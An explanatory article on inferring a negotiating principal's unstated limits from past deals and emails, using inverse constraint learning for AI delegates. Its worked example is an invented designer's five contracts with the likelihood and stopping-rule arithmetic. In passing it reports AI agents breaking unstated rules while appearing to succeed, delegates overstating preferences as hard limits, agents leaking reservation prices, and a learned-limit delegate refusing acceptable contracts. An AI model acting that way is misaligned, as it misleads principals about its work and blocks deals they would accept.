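# Inferring a person's negotiating limits from their past deals and correspondence

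## What the method infers and why a negotiating agent would need it

Inverse constraint learning is a group of machine-learning methods that infer which options a person treats as forbidden. The methods need a record of what the person did and a model of what the person was trying to achieve. Researchers developed them mainly for robots, vehicles and simulated control tasks, usually under the name inverse constrained reinforcement learning. The same reasoning might help an AI agent negotiating for somebody without knowing everything that person would refuse. The record would then be the person's past deals and correspondence.

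Much of the vocabulary comes from the law of agency. The *principal* is the person or firm being represented, the *delegate* is the AI agent that negotiates for them, and the *counterparty* is the other side, such as a landlord, an insurer or another person's AI agent. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, describe a delegate that talks with the principal, who briefs it, and at the same time with a counterparty, who probes it for information and concessions. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, sets out what the law expects of a human agent in the same role, including loyalty, confidentiality and obedience to the authority that the principal actually granted. A delegate is unlikely to stay within that authority if it does not know the limits.

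A *limit*, also called a side constraint, is something the principal will not agree to or do, whatever the counterparty offers. A photographer who never signs away copyright has a limit, while one who dislikes doing so but would for triple the fee has a price. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between soft preferences and hard constraints, and tracks how often AI delegates present a soft preference to a counterparty as a hard constraint.

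Two terms from bargaining theory are closely related to a limit. The principal's *best alternative* is what they would do if the talks failed. Their *reservation price* is the worst price they would accept rather than fall back on that alternative. If a neighbour has a standing offer of $300 for someone's bicycle, the owner should not sell it to a stranger for $280. If the neighbour loses interest, the owner's reservation price falls the same day. A limit does not change with the alternatives in this way.

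Software can easily confuse a person's minimum on each issue with a minimum for the whole deal. Ludwig (2008), in *Agent-Based Assistant for e-Negotiations*, describes an assistant for a singer negotiating a contract over concerts, songs, royalties and a signing bonus. The assistant asks the singer for a minimum on each issue. It scores the package of those minimums at 60 out of 100 and, for simplicity, treats every package that scores 60 or more as acceptable. On the singer's own ratings, a contract with the worst number of concerts and the best of everything else scores 70, so the assistant would recommend signing it, even if the singer would never have agreed to so few concerts.

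### Why principals leave limits unstated

If the agent asks its principal for a list of what they would refuse, the list is likely to be short, because people rarely list refusals to things nobody has yet proposed. *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf*, by Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, gives several other reasons. People are often unwilling or unable to answer a system's questions at length, and they tire of being asked. Many find it hard to put their preferences into words. Their answers also depend on context, so a person may accept terms framed as a gain and reject the same terms framed as a loss.

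Principals also benefit from keeping their reservation prices secret. Liu tested a simple rule-based negotiator that never revealed its principal's reservation price. It captured on average 0.70 of the available surplus, on a scale where 0 is a deal at the reservation price and 1 is the best deal within reach. When Liu added one sentence to its messages stating the reservation price, that figure fell to 0.00. This is a worst case, because the counterparty was a script that fully exploited every disclosure, which current AI counterparties often fail to do. Even so, a principal has reason to keep such figures out of letters to a counterparty, and some reason to hesitate before giving them to a delegate. The 17 AI models in Liu's main experiment disclosed the reservation price in 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model.

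Silence would matter less if delegates asked when in doubt, but evidence from other kinds of work suggests that they seldom do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of AI model and agent software on 48 office and command-line tasks. With every rule stated, the agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to the rules in 98.7%. When the researchers left the rules out of the instructions, completion stayed about the same, at 77.5%, but compliance fell to 4.7%, and no run both finished the task and kept to the rules. The researchers estimate that fully answering every question the agents asked would have raised compliance to only 9.4%. None of these tasks was a negotiation, and the test environments deliberately included tools for taking prohibited actions, so the 4.7% is not a forecast for ordinary use. The pattern is still worrying for a principal, because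 the finished work looks successful even when the agent has broken the rules.

### How delegates learn about their principals now

Current practice relies on interviews, written instructions and permission prompts. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long office marketplace, run in December 2025, in which the company's Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what bargaining style. The answers became the instructions for that employee's agent. The agents then negotiated without consulting anyone, which Anthropic does not recommend for real deployments. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

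Participants were broadly satisfied, but the interviews did not always bring out much detail, and one delegate bought its principal the exact snowboard he already owned. A ten-minute interview could miss a negotiating limit just as easily. Principals also cannot be relied on to notice poor representation afterwards. In parallel runs of the same market, employees whose delegates used a weaker model got worse prices but gave their deals almost the same fairness ratings as the other employees did.

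Pan and colleagues observe that negotiation benchmarks in which an agent acts for a user typically give the agent a fixed description of that user before the talks begin. Liu's benchmark, for example, includes the reservation price in the agent's instructions as a figure it must never go below. Such tests can show whether an agent obeys a limit it has been given, but not whether it can infer one.

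Consumer agents can now be given access to the deals and correspondence this method would use. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Meta's rival agent, Muse, already does some negotiating. In NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026), a retired technology worker in Houston who had given Muse access to his inbox says it cancelled one subscription by phone and bargained another down, saving him about $500 a year.

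According to Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, Meta's Muse agent asks permission before sensitive actions such as purchases, and OpenAI governs its Dot agents through permissions, custom rules and an automatic review step. A user who wants a particular limit respected must therefore write it down or catch the problem when the agent asks permission. Press accounts of the two products don't mention any step that searches a user's past refusals for limits.

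### A better option passed up

The central idea of inverse constraint learning is that when someone passes up a better option, this is evidence that the option was forbidden. Rejecting a bad offer is weak evidence of a limit, because the offer's being bad is enough to explain the rejection. When someone repeatedly turns down an attractive offer, a limit is one possible explanation.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace one version of the idea to earlier work on moving systems by Chou and colleagues, who generate routes that would have scored higher than the one the demonstrator took. A constraint may lie wherever those better routes go and the demonstrator never does. Because many different constraints might fit, Scobee and Sastry rank them by likelihood, meaning the probability of the recorded behaviour if a given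 set of constraints were the true one. In a test with human walkers, they first learned which routes people favour when crossing an empty space. The method could then detect a new obstacle from later recordings in which walkers stopped using some of those routes.

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older and better-known technique, starts from the same kind of record but infers what someone values. It produces a *reward*, a number for how good each option is to that person. A known weakness is that a great many rewards fit any one record. A reward of zero for every option fits all records, since no choice is then worse than any other. Inverse constraint learning usually avoids part of this problem by taking the reward as given and inferring only which options the person has ruled out.

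Treating a refusal as a very low reward rather than a constraint can lead to different predictions when the alternatives change. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A short path earns 10 and a detour earns 9, yet an expert always takes the detour. One learner infers that the short path is forbidden. Another infers that it carries a hidden penalty of, say, 1.5, which leaves it worth 8.5. Both predict the detour, so the expert's record can't show which is right. If the detour's value then drops to 8, the learner with the penalty switches to the short path, while the learner with the constraint stays on the detour.

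In a negotiation, the equivalent of that switch is a counterparty who raises the offer. A delegate that has learned to treat the principal's refusal as a penalty will accept once the offer is high enough, while one that has learned to treat it as a limit will keep refusing. Either could be right, depending on whether the principal would accept a high enough offer.

However, the method takes the reward as given, so somebody has to supply it, and an error in it can be mistaken for a limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, and that more than one set of constraints may do so even when the reward is fixed.

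### No test on negotiation records so far

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied constraint learning to a principal's own negotiation records. The applications Liu and colleagues discuss are autonomous driving, robot control and sports analytics.

The most closely related negotiation research tends to study the other party's limits. *Unanimously acceptable agreements for negotiation teams in unpredictable domains* (2016) describes work from 1998 in which Zeng and Sycara had a simulated buyer estimate a seller's reservation price and revise the estimate as the talks went on. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) probably uses the most similar technique. It trains a model on past negotiations to infer a private figure, such as a maximum budget, from the sequence and timing of offers. In that study, an outside adversary makes the inference, and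 the negotiations are simulated.

In *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* (2020), software agents tell each other which single terms they will reject outright, so that neither side wastes offers on them. The agents either receive these constraints in advance or deduce them. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), a literature review, lists more sophisticated ways of discovering constraints as an opportunity for the field. Ludwig had records of 88 human negotiations but used them to model how quickly people concede, and asked for the limits instead of inferring them. Applying constraint learning to a principal's deals and letters is therefore a proposal, supported by results from quite different tasks.

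### The choice model and Mara's five deals

To apply the idea to deals, the method needs a rule that connects what a person wants with what the person picks. The unit of choice is a *package*, one complete set of terms that the parties could have agreed in a given negotiation. Each package has a reward, which measures how good it is for the principal before any limit applies. Scobee and Sastry use a rule from earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person chooses each available option with probability proportional to e^reward, where e is about 2.718. For packages, the rule reads:

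P(package) = e^reward(package) ÷ the sum of e^reward over all available packages

The quantity e^reward is the package's *weight*. If one package has twice the weight of another, the person is twice as likely to choose it. Under this rule people usually take good packages but sometimes take a worse one, as real people do. Scobee and Sastry's full version multiplies the reward by an extra parameter that sets how consistent the person is. At zero the person chooses at random, and as the parameter grows they get closer to always picking the best option. Scobee and Sastry then fold the parameter into the reward, which shortens the formula.

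The rule assigns probability zero to every package that crosses a limit and leaves it out of the sum. The remaining packages share the probability in proportion to their weights. A dislike only lowers a package's weight, so the person still chooses that package now and then.

In a small invented example, a freelance designer named Mara has closed five deals with clients. In each, the client would have signed any of three packages. Under plain terms, Mara gets her normal fee on her normal payment schedule. Under exclusivity, the client pays a premium and Mara agrees not to work for its competitors. Under the third, the client pays her only after 90 days.

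| Package | Reward | Weight (e^reward) | Chance of being chosen if Mara has no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain terms | 0 | 1 | 32% |
| Exclusivity for a premium | 0.69 | 2 | 65% |
| Payment after 90 days | −2.30 | 0.1 | 3% |

Each percentage is a package's weight divided by 3.1, the sum of all the weights. If the weights are right and Mara has no limits, she should accept exclusivity in about two deals out of three, but she took plain terms all five times.

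Mara has never told anyone that she refuses exclusivity, and she may have no such rule. An agreement with an earlier client may prevent her from offering it, or she may value the premium less than the assumed weights imply. A delegate about to negotiate her sixth contract has only her five past deals and her letters as evidence.

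## Turning deals and letters into usable evidence

The data for each of Mara's five deals already listed three packages, the reward for each and the one she took. A real principal's archive consists of email threads, draft contracts, invoices and notes, and somebody has to build such a list from them. Researchers who work with simulated robots hardly face this problem, because the simulator already defines every move the robot could have made. There seems to be no established procedure for correspondence, but we can derive one from what the choice model needs.

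### One decision on one offer

The most useful unit of evidence is one decision by the principal on one offer, rather than a whole deal. Before signing a contract, a principal may have refused two offers and ignored a third. A table of signed contracts would leave out those three decisions, which are the most likely to involve a limit.

A new decision begins when the terms on offer change. Suppose a client asks Mara for exclusivity in three emails, at the same premium, and she declines each time. Her three refusals should count as one decision, because her reasons probably hadn't changed. If the client then doubles the premium, her next answer is a new and more informative decision.

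Silence after an offer may be a refusal, or the email may have gone to a spam folder. It seems reasonable to treat silence as a decision only when other evidence shows that the principal read the offer, such as a forwarded copy or a reply to another point in the same message. The other unanswered offers can stay in the table, labeled "unknown" so that nobody later mistakes them for refusals.

### Rebuilding the options

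For each decision, the software then needs a list of the packages the principal could have had at that moment. Under the choice rule, an error in this list changes every package's probability. If a client's legal department would have blocked the exclusivity deal, the software can learn nothing about Mara from her not taking it. The software also loses evidence if the list omits an attractive package that was available and that she passed up.

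When listing the options a principal had, the safest to include are written offers that the counterparty had not yet withdrawn. Terms that the same counterparty accepted a week later are nearly as safe. The principal could also always walk away, but the value of doing so depends on their best alternative on that date, so the software needs information about what other work or buyers they had. Identifying these options requires reading the counterparty's half of the correspondence, which intrudes on other people's privacy.

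Adding packages that the counterparty never offered but would probably have accepted requires guessing the counterparty's own hidden limits, and language models have not been very good at this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, measured the skill with a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. They had 13 language models haggle over a single price in the same 1,800 simulated negotiations, each lasting up to ten rounds. The counterparty was a program with a hidden reservation price, level of urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). A separate language model put the program's moves into words but could not change them. Because the researchers knew the hidden values, they could check the estimates each model gave as it negotiated.

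Zhang and colleagues break the errors down by property for ten of the models. On a 100-point price scale, nine of these misjudged the reservation price by 10.6 to 12.6 points on average, and GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, was off by 21.5. These errors are large compared with the gap between the buyer's and the seller's reservation prices, which had a median of 24.6 points where a deal was possible. The ten models identified the stance correctly 39% to 46% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. For every frontier model, the combined error stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds.

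The models also handled verbal hints badly. All 13 captured a smaller share of the surplus when the program's messages gave accurate clues to its stance than when the messages were noncommittal.

An archive is easier to work from in some ways, since the software can read the whole thread, including how it ended. Newer models may also do better. But an 11-point error when the room for agreement is 25 points would put many packages on the wrong side of the principal's limit. Until someone shows better results, the main scoring should probably use only packages backed by written evidence. The same numbers are a reason to keep the table instead of asking a language model to read the thread and name the principal's limits.

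### Candidate limits and rewards

The method can only score limits that somebody has written down, so the next step is to write a finite list of candidate limits. Each must be a condition that software can check against any package and answer yes or no, such as "fee below $5,000" or "client owns the copyright". "Unreasonable payment terms" does not qualify until somebody chooses a number of days. For quantities such as days or dollars, a few round cut-offs are usually enough.

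Good sources of candidate limits include clauses the principal struck from draft contracts and terms common in the trade but absent from everything the principal has signed. The list should still be fairly short, because twenty candidates can combine in more than a million ways, and most archives hold far too few decisions to distinguish among them.

Omissions from the list are a more serious problem than its length. Suppose Mara objects to contracts longer than six months, not to exclusivity, but every exclusivity offer she received came with a one-year contract. If the list includes exclusivity but not contract length, the software will attribute her refusals to exclusivity. Her delegate may then turn down a three-month exclusive deal that she would gladly have signed.

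Each package also needs a reward. The software can ask the principal to rate the terms, as Ludwig's assistant did with the singer, or estimate the reward from past choices. But if it learns from all of Mara's decisions, including those where she turned down exclusivity, it will treat her refusals as dislike and lower the reward for exclusivity. The lower reward will then fully explain the refusals, so they won't be evidence of a limit. The software should instead learn how she values money, time and prompt payment from decisions in which no package crossed a candidate limit.

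We still can't tell from such decisions how much Mara minds the inconvenience of exclusivity itself, and the size we assume for it matters a good deal. If the true reward of exclusivity is −0.69 instead of 0.69, a Mara without limits picks plain terms 63% of the time instead of 32%, so a run of plain deals is much less surprising. Whoever prepares the table should record where each reward came from, so that the doubtful ones can be varied later.

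### One exchange and the row it becomes

This invented exchange led to one of Mara's five deals. On 3 March, a furniture company's marketing manager wrote to her: "We can pay your usual $6,000 on your usual terms. If you'd agree not to design for other furniture brands this year, I can get that up to $7,500. Accounts would also love 90 days to pay, but no pressure." Mara answered the next day: "Let's go with the $6,000 and my usual terms. I can start on the 10th."

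Assume that the candidate list has three entries: no exclusivity, no payment later than 60 days, and no fee below $5,000. The exchange then becomes this row:

| Decision | Packages open, with rewards | Chosen | Limits tested | Limits crossed by an open package but not tested | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's reply, 4 March | Plain terms, $6,000 (0); exclusivity, $7,500 (0.69); payment after 90 days, $6,000 (−2.30); no deal (−4.60) | Plain terms | No exclusivity | No payment later than 60 days | None |

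A decision tests a limit if the person could have crossed it and would have gained by doing so. Mara's reply tested the candidate limit on exclusivity, because the client offered exclusivity in writing and its reward is higher than that of plain terms. The 90-day package crosses the payment limit, but it was a worse deal than plain terms, so she had reason to pass it up even without such a limit. No package on offer had a fee below $5,000, so the row has no bearing on whether that is her minimum fee.

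Walking away gets a very low reward because Mara had no other work that month. Its weight is about 0.01, so it barely changes the percentages in the earlier table. The last column stays empty because Mara gave no reason, and the software should not supply one. A single test is weak evidence of a limit, since she would often have taken plain terms even if she had no limit. The number of tests needed depends on how tempting each one was.

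### What a counter-offer reveals

Many messages in a negotiation are counter-offers. Restificar and Haddawy, in *Inferring implicit preferences from negotiation actions*, show how to treat a counter-offer as a choice to gamble. The person gives up a certain deal, the offer on the table, for a chance of a better deal and a risk of none. Choosing that gamble reveals something about the person's preferences.

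In their example, a seller asks $57 and the buyer holds out for $54. Let p be the buyer's own estimate of the chance that the seller lets the talks fail, and let U measure how good an outcome is for the buyer. Holding out makes sense only if:

(1 − p) × U($54) + p × U(no deal) > U($57)

An observer who knows neither p nor U can still infer that the buyer prefers the gamble to a certain deal at $57. The gamble must be worth less to the buyer than a certain deal at $54, because it may end in no deal. So the certain price that the buyer would find as good as the gamble, which economists call the certainty equivalent, lies between $54 and $57.

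Restificar and Haddawy also prove that the buyer would rather hold out for $54 than pay any price above $57, and would take any price below $54 rather than hold out. A single reply therefore yields a set of comparisons that can serve as training data. The researchers trained a neural network on such comparisons and report significant predictive accuracy on synthetic data, with an average of only five pairs of exchanges per negotiation.

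None of this shows that $57 was beyond the buyer's limit. The paper's decision rule implies that it was within the limit, because a negotiator in this model makes a counter-offer only when the offer on the table is still better than no deal, and otherwise rejects it. That part of the rule would mislead a delegate looking for limits, because people often answer an unacceptable proposal with an acceptable one. Mara, for example, might reply to an exclusivity offer by proposing non-exclusive terms even if she would never sign an exclusive contract.

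It is safer to record only that she preferred holding out to accepting. Stronger conclusions should be based on cases in which she let the talks fail. Losing a client over exclusivity in a month when she had no other work would be much better evidence than any number of counter-offers.

### Stated limits and bluffs

Restificar and Haddawy also assume that negotiators do not bluff. The buyer in their example claims to be able to afford only $54 and calls it a last offer, but the method uses the prices and ignores the remarks. A delegate searching for limits will be tempted to use such remarks because they often state a limit explicitly. They belong in the records, but in a separate table from the choices, with a note of who wrote them, to whom and when.

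A letter telling a client "We never go below $5,000" may be a bluff, and professional rules for American lawyers allow for this. ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game* explains that Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules forbids a lawyer who is representing a client from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. Under Comment 2 to the rule, in the version Washington Courts publishes for that state, negotiators by convention do not ordinarily take certain statements as statements of material fact. These usually include estimates of price or value and a party's intentions as to an acceptable settlement.

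The State Bar of California's *Formal Opinion Interim No. 12-0007* (2014), a draft the Bar has since replaced, applies the same idea to an accident claim. A lawyer says the injured client will never take less than $375,000, though the client will settle for $175,000. The draft classes this as allowable puffery, but it does not allow the lawyer to claim that the client earned $75,000 a year when the client earned $50,000.

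The stricter standard also applies to claims about formal decisions. The Oregon State Bar quotes an American Bar Association opinion that bars lawyers from saying a board of directors has formally disapproved any settlement above $50 if the board has authorised more. So in a lawyer's letter, "our board voted against this" is better evidence of a limit than "we would never accept this". This distinction may not hold for principals who write their own letters, because lawyers' rules don't bind them.

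Outside legal practice, too, people often misstate their positions. Thompson, in *Negotiation Tips*, says about 90 percent of "final offer" claims are untrue, although the figure comes from an advice column, not an experiment. Van Zant, Kennedy and Kray, in *The Psychological and Relational Consequences of Undetected Negotiator Deception*, cite research on negotiators who misrepresent their interests or omit facts relevant to the other side's bottom line.

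Experiments suggest that the habit is hard to change. In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, Parco and Murphy (2012) added a bonus for reaching a settlement. In some cases, the bonus was large enough to make an honest bid the best strategy whatever the other side did. Participants still shaded their bids, offering less than they would pay or asking more than they would accept. An opening price in the choice records can therefore be as misleading as a stated minimum.

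How far to trust a claimed limit also depends on the situation. *Power and deception in ultimatum bargaining* reports experiments in which more of the people facing a take-it-or-leave-it offer used deception when their position was weak. *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (Croson, Boles and Murnighan, 2000) found that exposing the lies of people who made such offers had little effect on their later behavior, even though the other side rejected their offers more often. A limit that Mara claimed while she was short of work therefore deserves extra doubt, and the fact that a client has caught her bluffing before is little reason to trust her next claim more.

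A general rate of bluffing would be a poor guide to one person. A more direct check is to list every limit the principal has claimed in writing in the archive and count how often they later signed a deal that crossed one.

The same words are stronger evidence in a message to a colleague, whom the principal usually has no reason to mislead. If Mara tells her bookkeeper "I don't do exclusives, so ignore that clause", she is probably describing a real rule. An internal message can also expose a bluff, such as "tell them $5,000 is our floor and see what they say". But internal statements can still mislead, because a manager may give the sales staff a stricter minimum than the true one to stop them from offering discounts too early.

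A stated limit is worth adding to the candidate list, however much weight it deserves. The principal's choices can then count as evidence for or against it.

### Misread offers

Software can have trouble telling statements from choices. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) point out that in free-form dialogue it is unclear whether a price is a binding offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market. They avoid the problem in their experiments by giving the negotiating models separate commands for making offers and sending messages. Old emails don't separate the two. "Other studios would charge $8,000" contains a price but no offer, and "what if we said $6,500?" could be an offer or a hypothetical. Replies also usually quote earlier messages, so software can easily count one offer several times.

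Some of these mistakes do much more damage than others. If the software misses one refusal, the evidence for a limit becomes slightly weaker. But if it reads a 30-day payment clause as 90 days in one signed contract, it rules out a payment limit that the principal really holds, because the choice rule assigns zero probability to any package that a limit forbids. A human should therefore check every row in which the principal appears to have crossed a candidate limit. Each row should link to the original passage to make this quick.

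Future records can be much cleaner if a delegate makes its offers through separate commands, as the models of Bergemann and colleagues do. The log then shows which prices were offers.

### What the archive leaves out

Even a perfect reading of the archive would be incomplete, because people often settle difficult points by phone. If the furniture company withdrew its exclusivity offer in a call on the evening of 3 March, Mara was choosing from different options than the table lists when she emailed the next day. Calendar entries and phrases such as "as discussed" can identify rows where a call probably came between the offer and the reply, and those rows should count for less.

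A firmly held limit can leave fewer traces than a mild reluctance, because it can stop negotiations before they begin. Mara may delete enquiries from agencies that always insist on exclusivity, or clients may have heard that she refuses it and stopped asking. Her archive would then contain few refusals. Filing habits can make this worse, since a business that keeps its signed contracts but throws away its failed bids discards most of the decisions that could reveal a limit.

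It also matters who wrote the letter. A refusal signed by Mara's assistant might come from Mara's instructions, or it might be the assistant's guess or a paragraph left over from a template. If forty letters contain the same template paragraph, they are evidence of at most one decision, Mara's approval of the template. AI drafts raise the same question of authorship, and they may also overstate her position by presenting a preference as a limit, the behaviour that Pan and colleagues track.

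The delegate's own letters are the riskiest evidence. Once the delegate concludes that Mara refuses exclusivity, it will decline exclusive contracts on her behalf, and those refusals will enter the archive. If the software later counts them as her decisions, an early mistake will seem better supported after every negotiation. Only decisions that Mara made herself or explicitly approved should count as hers.

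## Scoring candidate limits by maximum likelihood

Scobee and Sastry's method scores each set of candidate limits by the likelihood of a record of choices under those limits, then keeps the set with the highest score. They developed it for routes through a space, but the arithmetic is the same for packages in a contract negotiation.

### From the choice rule to a score

In symbols, the choice rule gives a package with reward R the probability e^R ÷ Z, where Z is the sum of all the weights. Let Z(C) be the same sum over only the packages that a set of limits, C, leaves open. If the record D holds N decisions with the same packages on offer each time, and no decision affects another, their probabilities multiply:

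P(D | C) = e^(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) ÷ Z(C)^N

This holds as long as C allows every package the principal chose. If C forbids even one, the likelihood is zero.

The numerator contains only the rewards of the chosen packages, so it is the same for any limits we try. Only Z(C) varies, and a smaller Z(C) means a higher likelihood. Z(C) shrinks most when C removes packages with large weights, which are the ones the principal would otherwise have been most likely to choose. The best set of limits is therefore the one that rules out the most probability without ruling out any package the principal chose. Ruling out low-reward packages barely changes the score, because the principal would rarely have picked them.

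Scobee and Sastry assume that all sets of limits are equally probable before anyone looks at the record, which the Bayesian methods in the next section do not. They also assume that every demonstration takes place in the same environment, so all demonstrations share one Z(C). Two clients seldom offer the same packages, so an archive of deals needs a separate Z(C) for each decision. The comparison is still easy to compute. A limit that removes a share p of the probability in one decision multiplies the likelihood of that decision by 1 ÷ (1 − p). Removing half the probability doubles the likelihood, while removing 1% raises it by about 1%. If no package on offer crosses the limit, the decision doesn't affect the limit's score.

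### Mara's likelihoods

If we leave out the option of walking away, the weights in Mara's five deals are 1 for plain terms, 2 for exclusivity and 0.1 for payment after 90 days. She chose plain terms in all five.

| Limits | Z | Chance of plain terms in one deal | Likelihood of five plain deals | Compared with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 32% | 0.0035 | 1 |
| No 90-day terms | 3.0 | 33% | 0.0041 | 1.18 times |
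| No exclusivity | 1.1 | 91% | 0.62 | 178 times |
| Both | 1.0 | 100% | 1 | 286 times |

A limit on exclusivity makes each plain deal 2.8 times as probable, and five such deals together 178 times as probable. A limit on 90-day terms makes each deal only 1.03 times as probable. The third candidate on her list, a minimum fee of $5,000, does not change the deals' probability at all.

The odds that Mara refuses exclusivity depend on how common such a rule is among designers as well as on the factor of 178, so they may not be 178 to 1. The factor also depends heavily on the assumed rewards. If the reward for exclusivity were −0.69 instead of 0.69, the factor would be 6.5.

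The set with both limits, in the last row of the table, has the highest likelihood, even though none of the five deals tested a limit on 90-day terms. Adding a limit never lowers the likelihood unless it forbids something the principal chose. A search that only maximises likelihood will therefore keep adding limits until they allow only what the principal chose.

### Adding limits one at a time

Scobee and Sastry deal with this by adding limits one at a time and stopping when the next one explains too little. Applied to packages, their algorithm works like this:

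1. Discard every candidate limit that would forbid a package the principal chose.
2. For each remaining candidate, add up the probability of the packages it would remove, given the limits already accepted.
3. Pick the candidate that removes the most probability.
4. Measure how much closer the model's predictions come to the record. If the improvement is no larger than a set threshold, stop without adding the candidate. Otherwise accept it and go back to step 2.

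Computer scientists call such an algorithm greedy, because it takes the best next step without looking ahead. It can produce a worse combination when limits overlap. Suppose a ban on contracts longer than a year would remove 40% of the probability, half from long exclusive contracts and half from long contracts with unlimited revisions. A ban on exclusivity would remove 35%, as would a ban on unlimited revisions, and no package has both terms. The greedy algorithm starts with the ban on long contracts. Either of the other bans then adds only 15 points, for a total of 55%, while those two bans together would remove 70%.

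There is a guarantee on how bad this can get. Scobee and Sastry show that their problem has the same structure as a classic one, maximum coverage, and carry over a known result. After i steps, the greedy set removes at least this fraction of the probability that the best possible set of i limits would remove:

1 − ((i − 1) ÷ i)^i

The fraction is 100% for one limit, 75% for two and 70% for three, and it falls towards 63% as the number of limits grows. In the example above, the greedy pair's fraction is 55 ÷ 70, or 79%.

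The guarantee matters less for a delegate than for a robot. A robot's map may have thousands of squares, any of which could be forbidden, while a principal's candidate list might have ten entries. Ten candidates make 1,024 combinations, and a computer can score them all almost instantly. The guarantee also covers only how much probability the limits remove, and a set can remove a lot of probability even if the principal holds none of the limits in it.

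### When to stop

The threshold in step 4 applies to the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it here, take each package's share of the principal's choices and compare it with the probability that the model predicted:

KL divergence = sum over packages of share × ln(share ÷ predicted probability)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and packages the principal never chose contribute nothing. The result is zero when the predictions match the shares exactly.

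Mara chose plain terms in every deal, so the formula reduces to ln(1 ÷ the predicted probability of plain terms), which equals ln Z. With no limits, this is 1.13. Adding a limit on exclusivity lowers it to 0.095, a gain of 1.04. Adding the limit on 90-day terms as well would lower it to zero, a further gain of 0.095. That is below the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their main experiments, so the search stops with one limit, no exclusivity.

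A threshold of 0.1 requires a new limit to remove at least 9.5% of the remaining probability, and the 90-day limit removes 9.1%. If the 90-day package had a weight of 0.11 instead of 0.1, the second gain would have been 0.104, and the algorithm would have inferred that Mara refuses late payment. Nobody can estimate the reward of a contract that precisely. Scobee and Sastry chose 0.1 because it gave a good balance in their simulated test. That value has no special meaning for contracts, so anyone using the method on deals should at least check whether the answer changes at 0.05 and 0.2.

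The stopping rule has a more serious problem with small archives. Scobee and Sastry chose KL divergence because it depends only on the shares and not on the number of demonstrations, so it doesn't reflect how much evidence there is. If Mara had closed a single deal, on plain terms, her share of plain deals would still be 100% and the gain from a limit on exclusivity would still be 1.04. The algorithm would accept the limit because of one choice that she would have made 32% of the time even without it. The likelihood would have risen only 2.8-fold, which better reflects how weak the evidence is. A delegate should look at both figures, and should probably not accept a limit when the likelihood has risen by so little.

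### Tests on a grid and on human walkers

Scobee and Sastry's first experiment used a simulated 9-by-9 grid. Agents travelled from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, could move in eight directions and preferred short routes. The researchers hid several constraints, including bans on certain squares, certain moves and one type of terrain. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm identified one constraint of each kind, all of them real. It missed others, such as a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Agents heading for the bottom right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising.

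The researchers then varied the number of demonstrations and the threshold, and measured *false positives*, the share of inferred constraints that did not exist. This share fell with more demonstrations and rose with lower thresholds. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints could fit the record extremely well and still include many false ones. Mara has only five deals, and many principals will have made few decisions that bear on a particular limit.

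In the second experiment, 16 volunteers walked on a floor that the researchers had divided into one-foot squares. The algorithm missed some of the squares the obstacle covered, but the squares it did mark made people unlikely to reach the rest. It also marked three empty squares. The walkers had a simple goal, and the researchers had measured their preferences beforehand. A principal's preferences in a negotiation are harder to determine, so we should expect more errors of this kind.

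### Forbidding everything the principal never did

The method only works if the list of candidate limits is restricted. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any combination of situations and actions can count as a constraint, the best-scoring answer is always to forbid everything that does not appear in the record. A delegate that learned limits this way would refuse every contract unlike the ones its principal had already signed.

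Scobee and Sastry suggest drawing candidates from a library of plausible constraints, or penalising large sets. Their own algorithm relies on small candidates and a stopping rule, which reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) still uses a greedy search with a threshold on KL divergence, but extends it to a mixture of experts who have different preferences and obey the same constraints. The algorithm must work out those preferences as it goes. On a 6-by-6 grid, some simulated travellers preferred grass, others preferred rocks, and none could enter water. From 20 unlabelled routes, the algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several dry squares because nobody had gone there.

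That extension would suit a firm whose sales staff have different styles but answer to the same management. It would be risky if the firm's past contracts were the only guide to what is allowed, since nobody has yet proposed most of the contracts that would be acceptable.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use more varied evidence in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. They assume that an expert performs several tasks with different rewards under the same constraints. A kitchen robot, for example, should not break plates whether it is serving food or clearing up. If the expert avoids an option in one task, it may have been useless there. But the same option may be valuable in another task, and the expert's choice then shows whether it is forbidden. In simulated control tasks, this variety allowed the researchers to identify constraints that a learner with a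 single task would struggle to find. Their theory also shows that to be certain of the exact constraint, they need as many distinct expert behaviours as there are combinations of situation and action.

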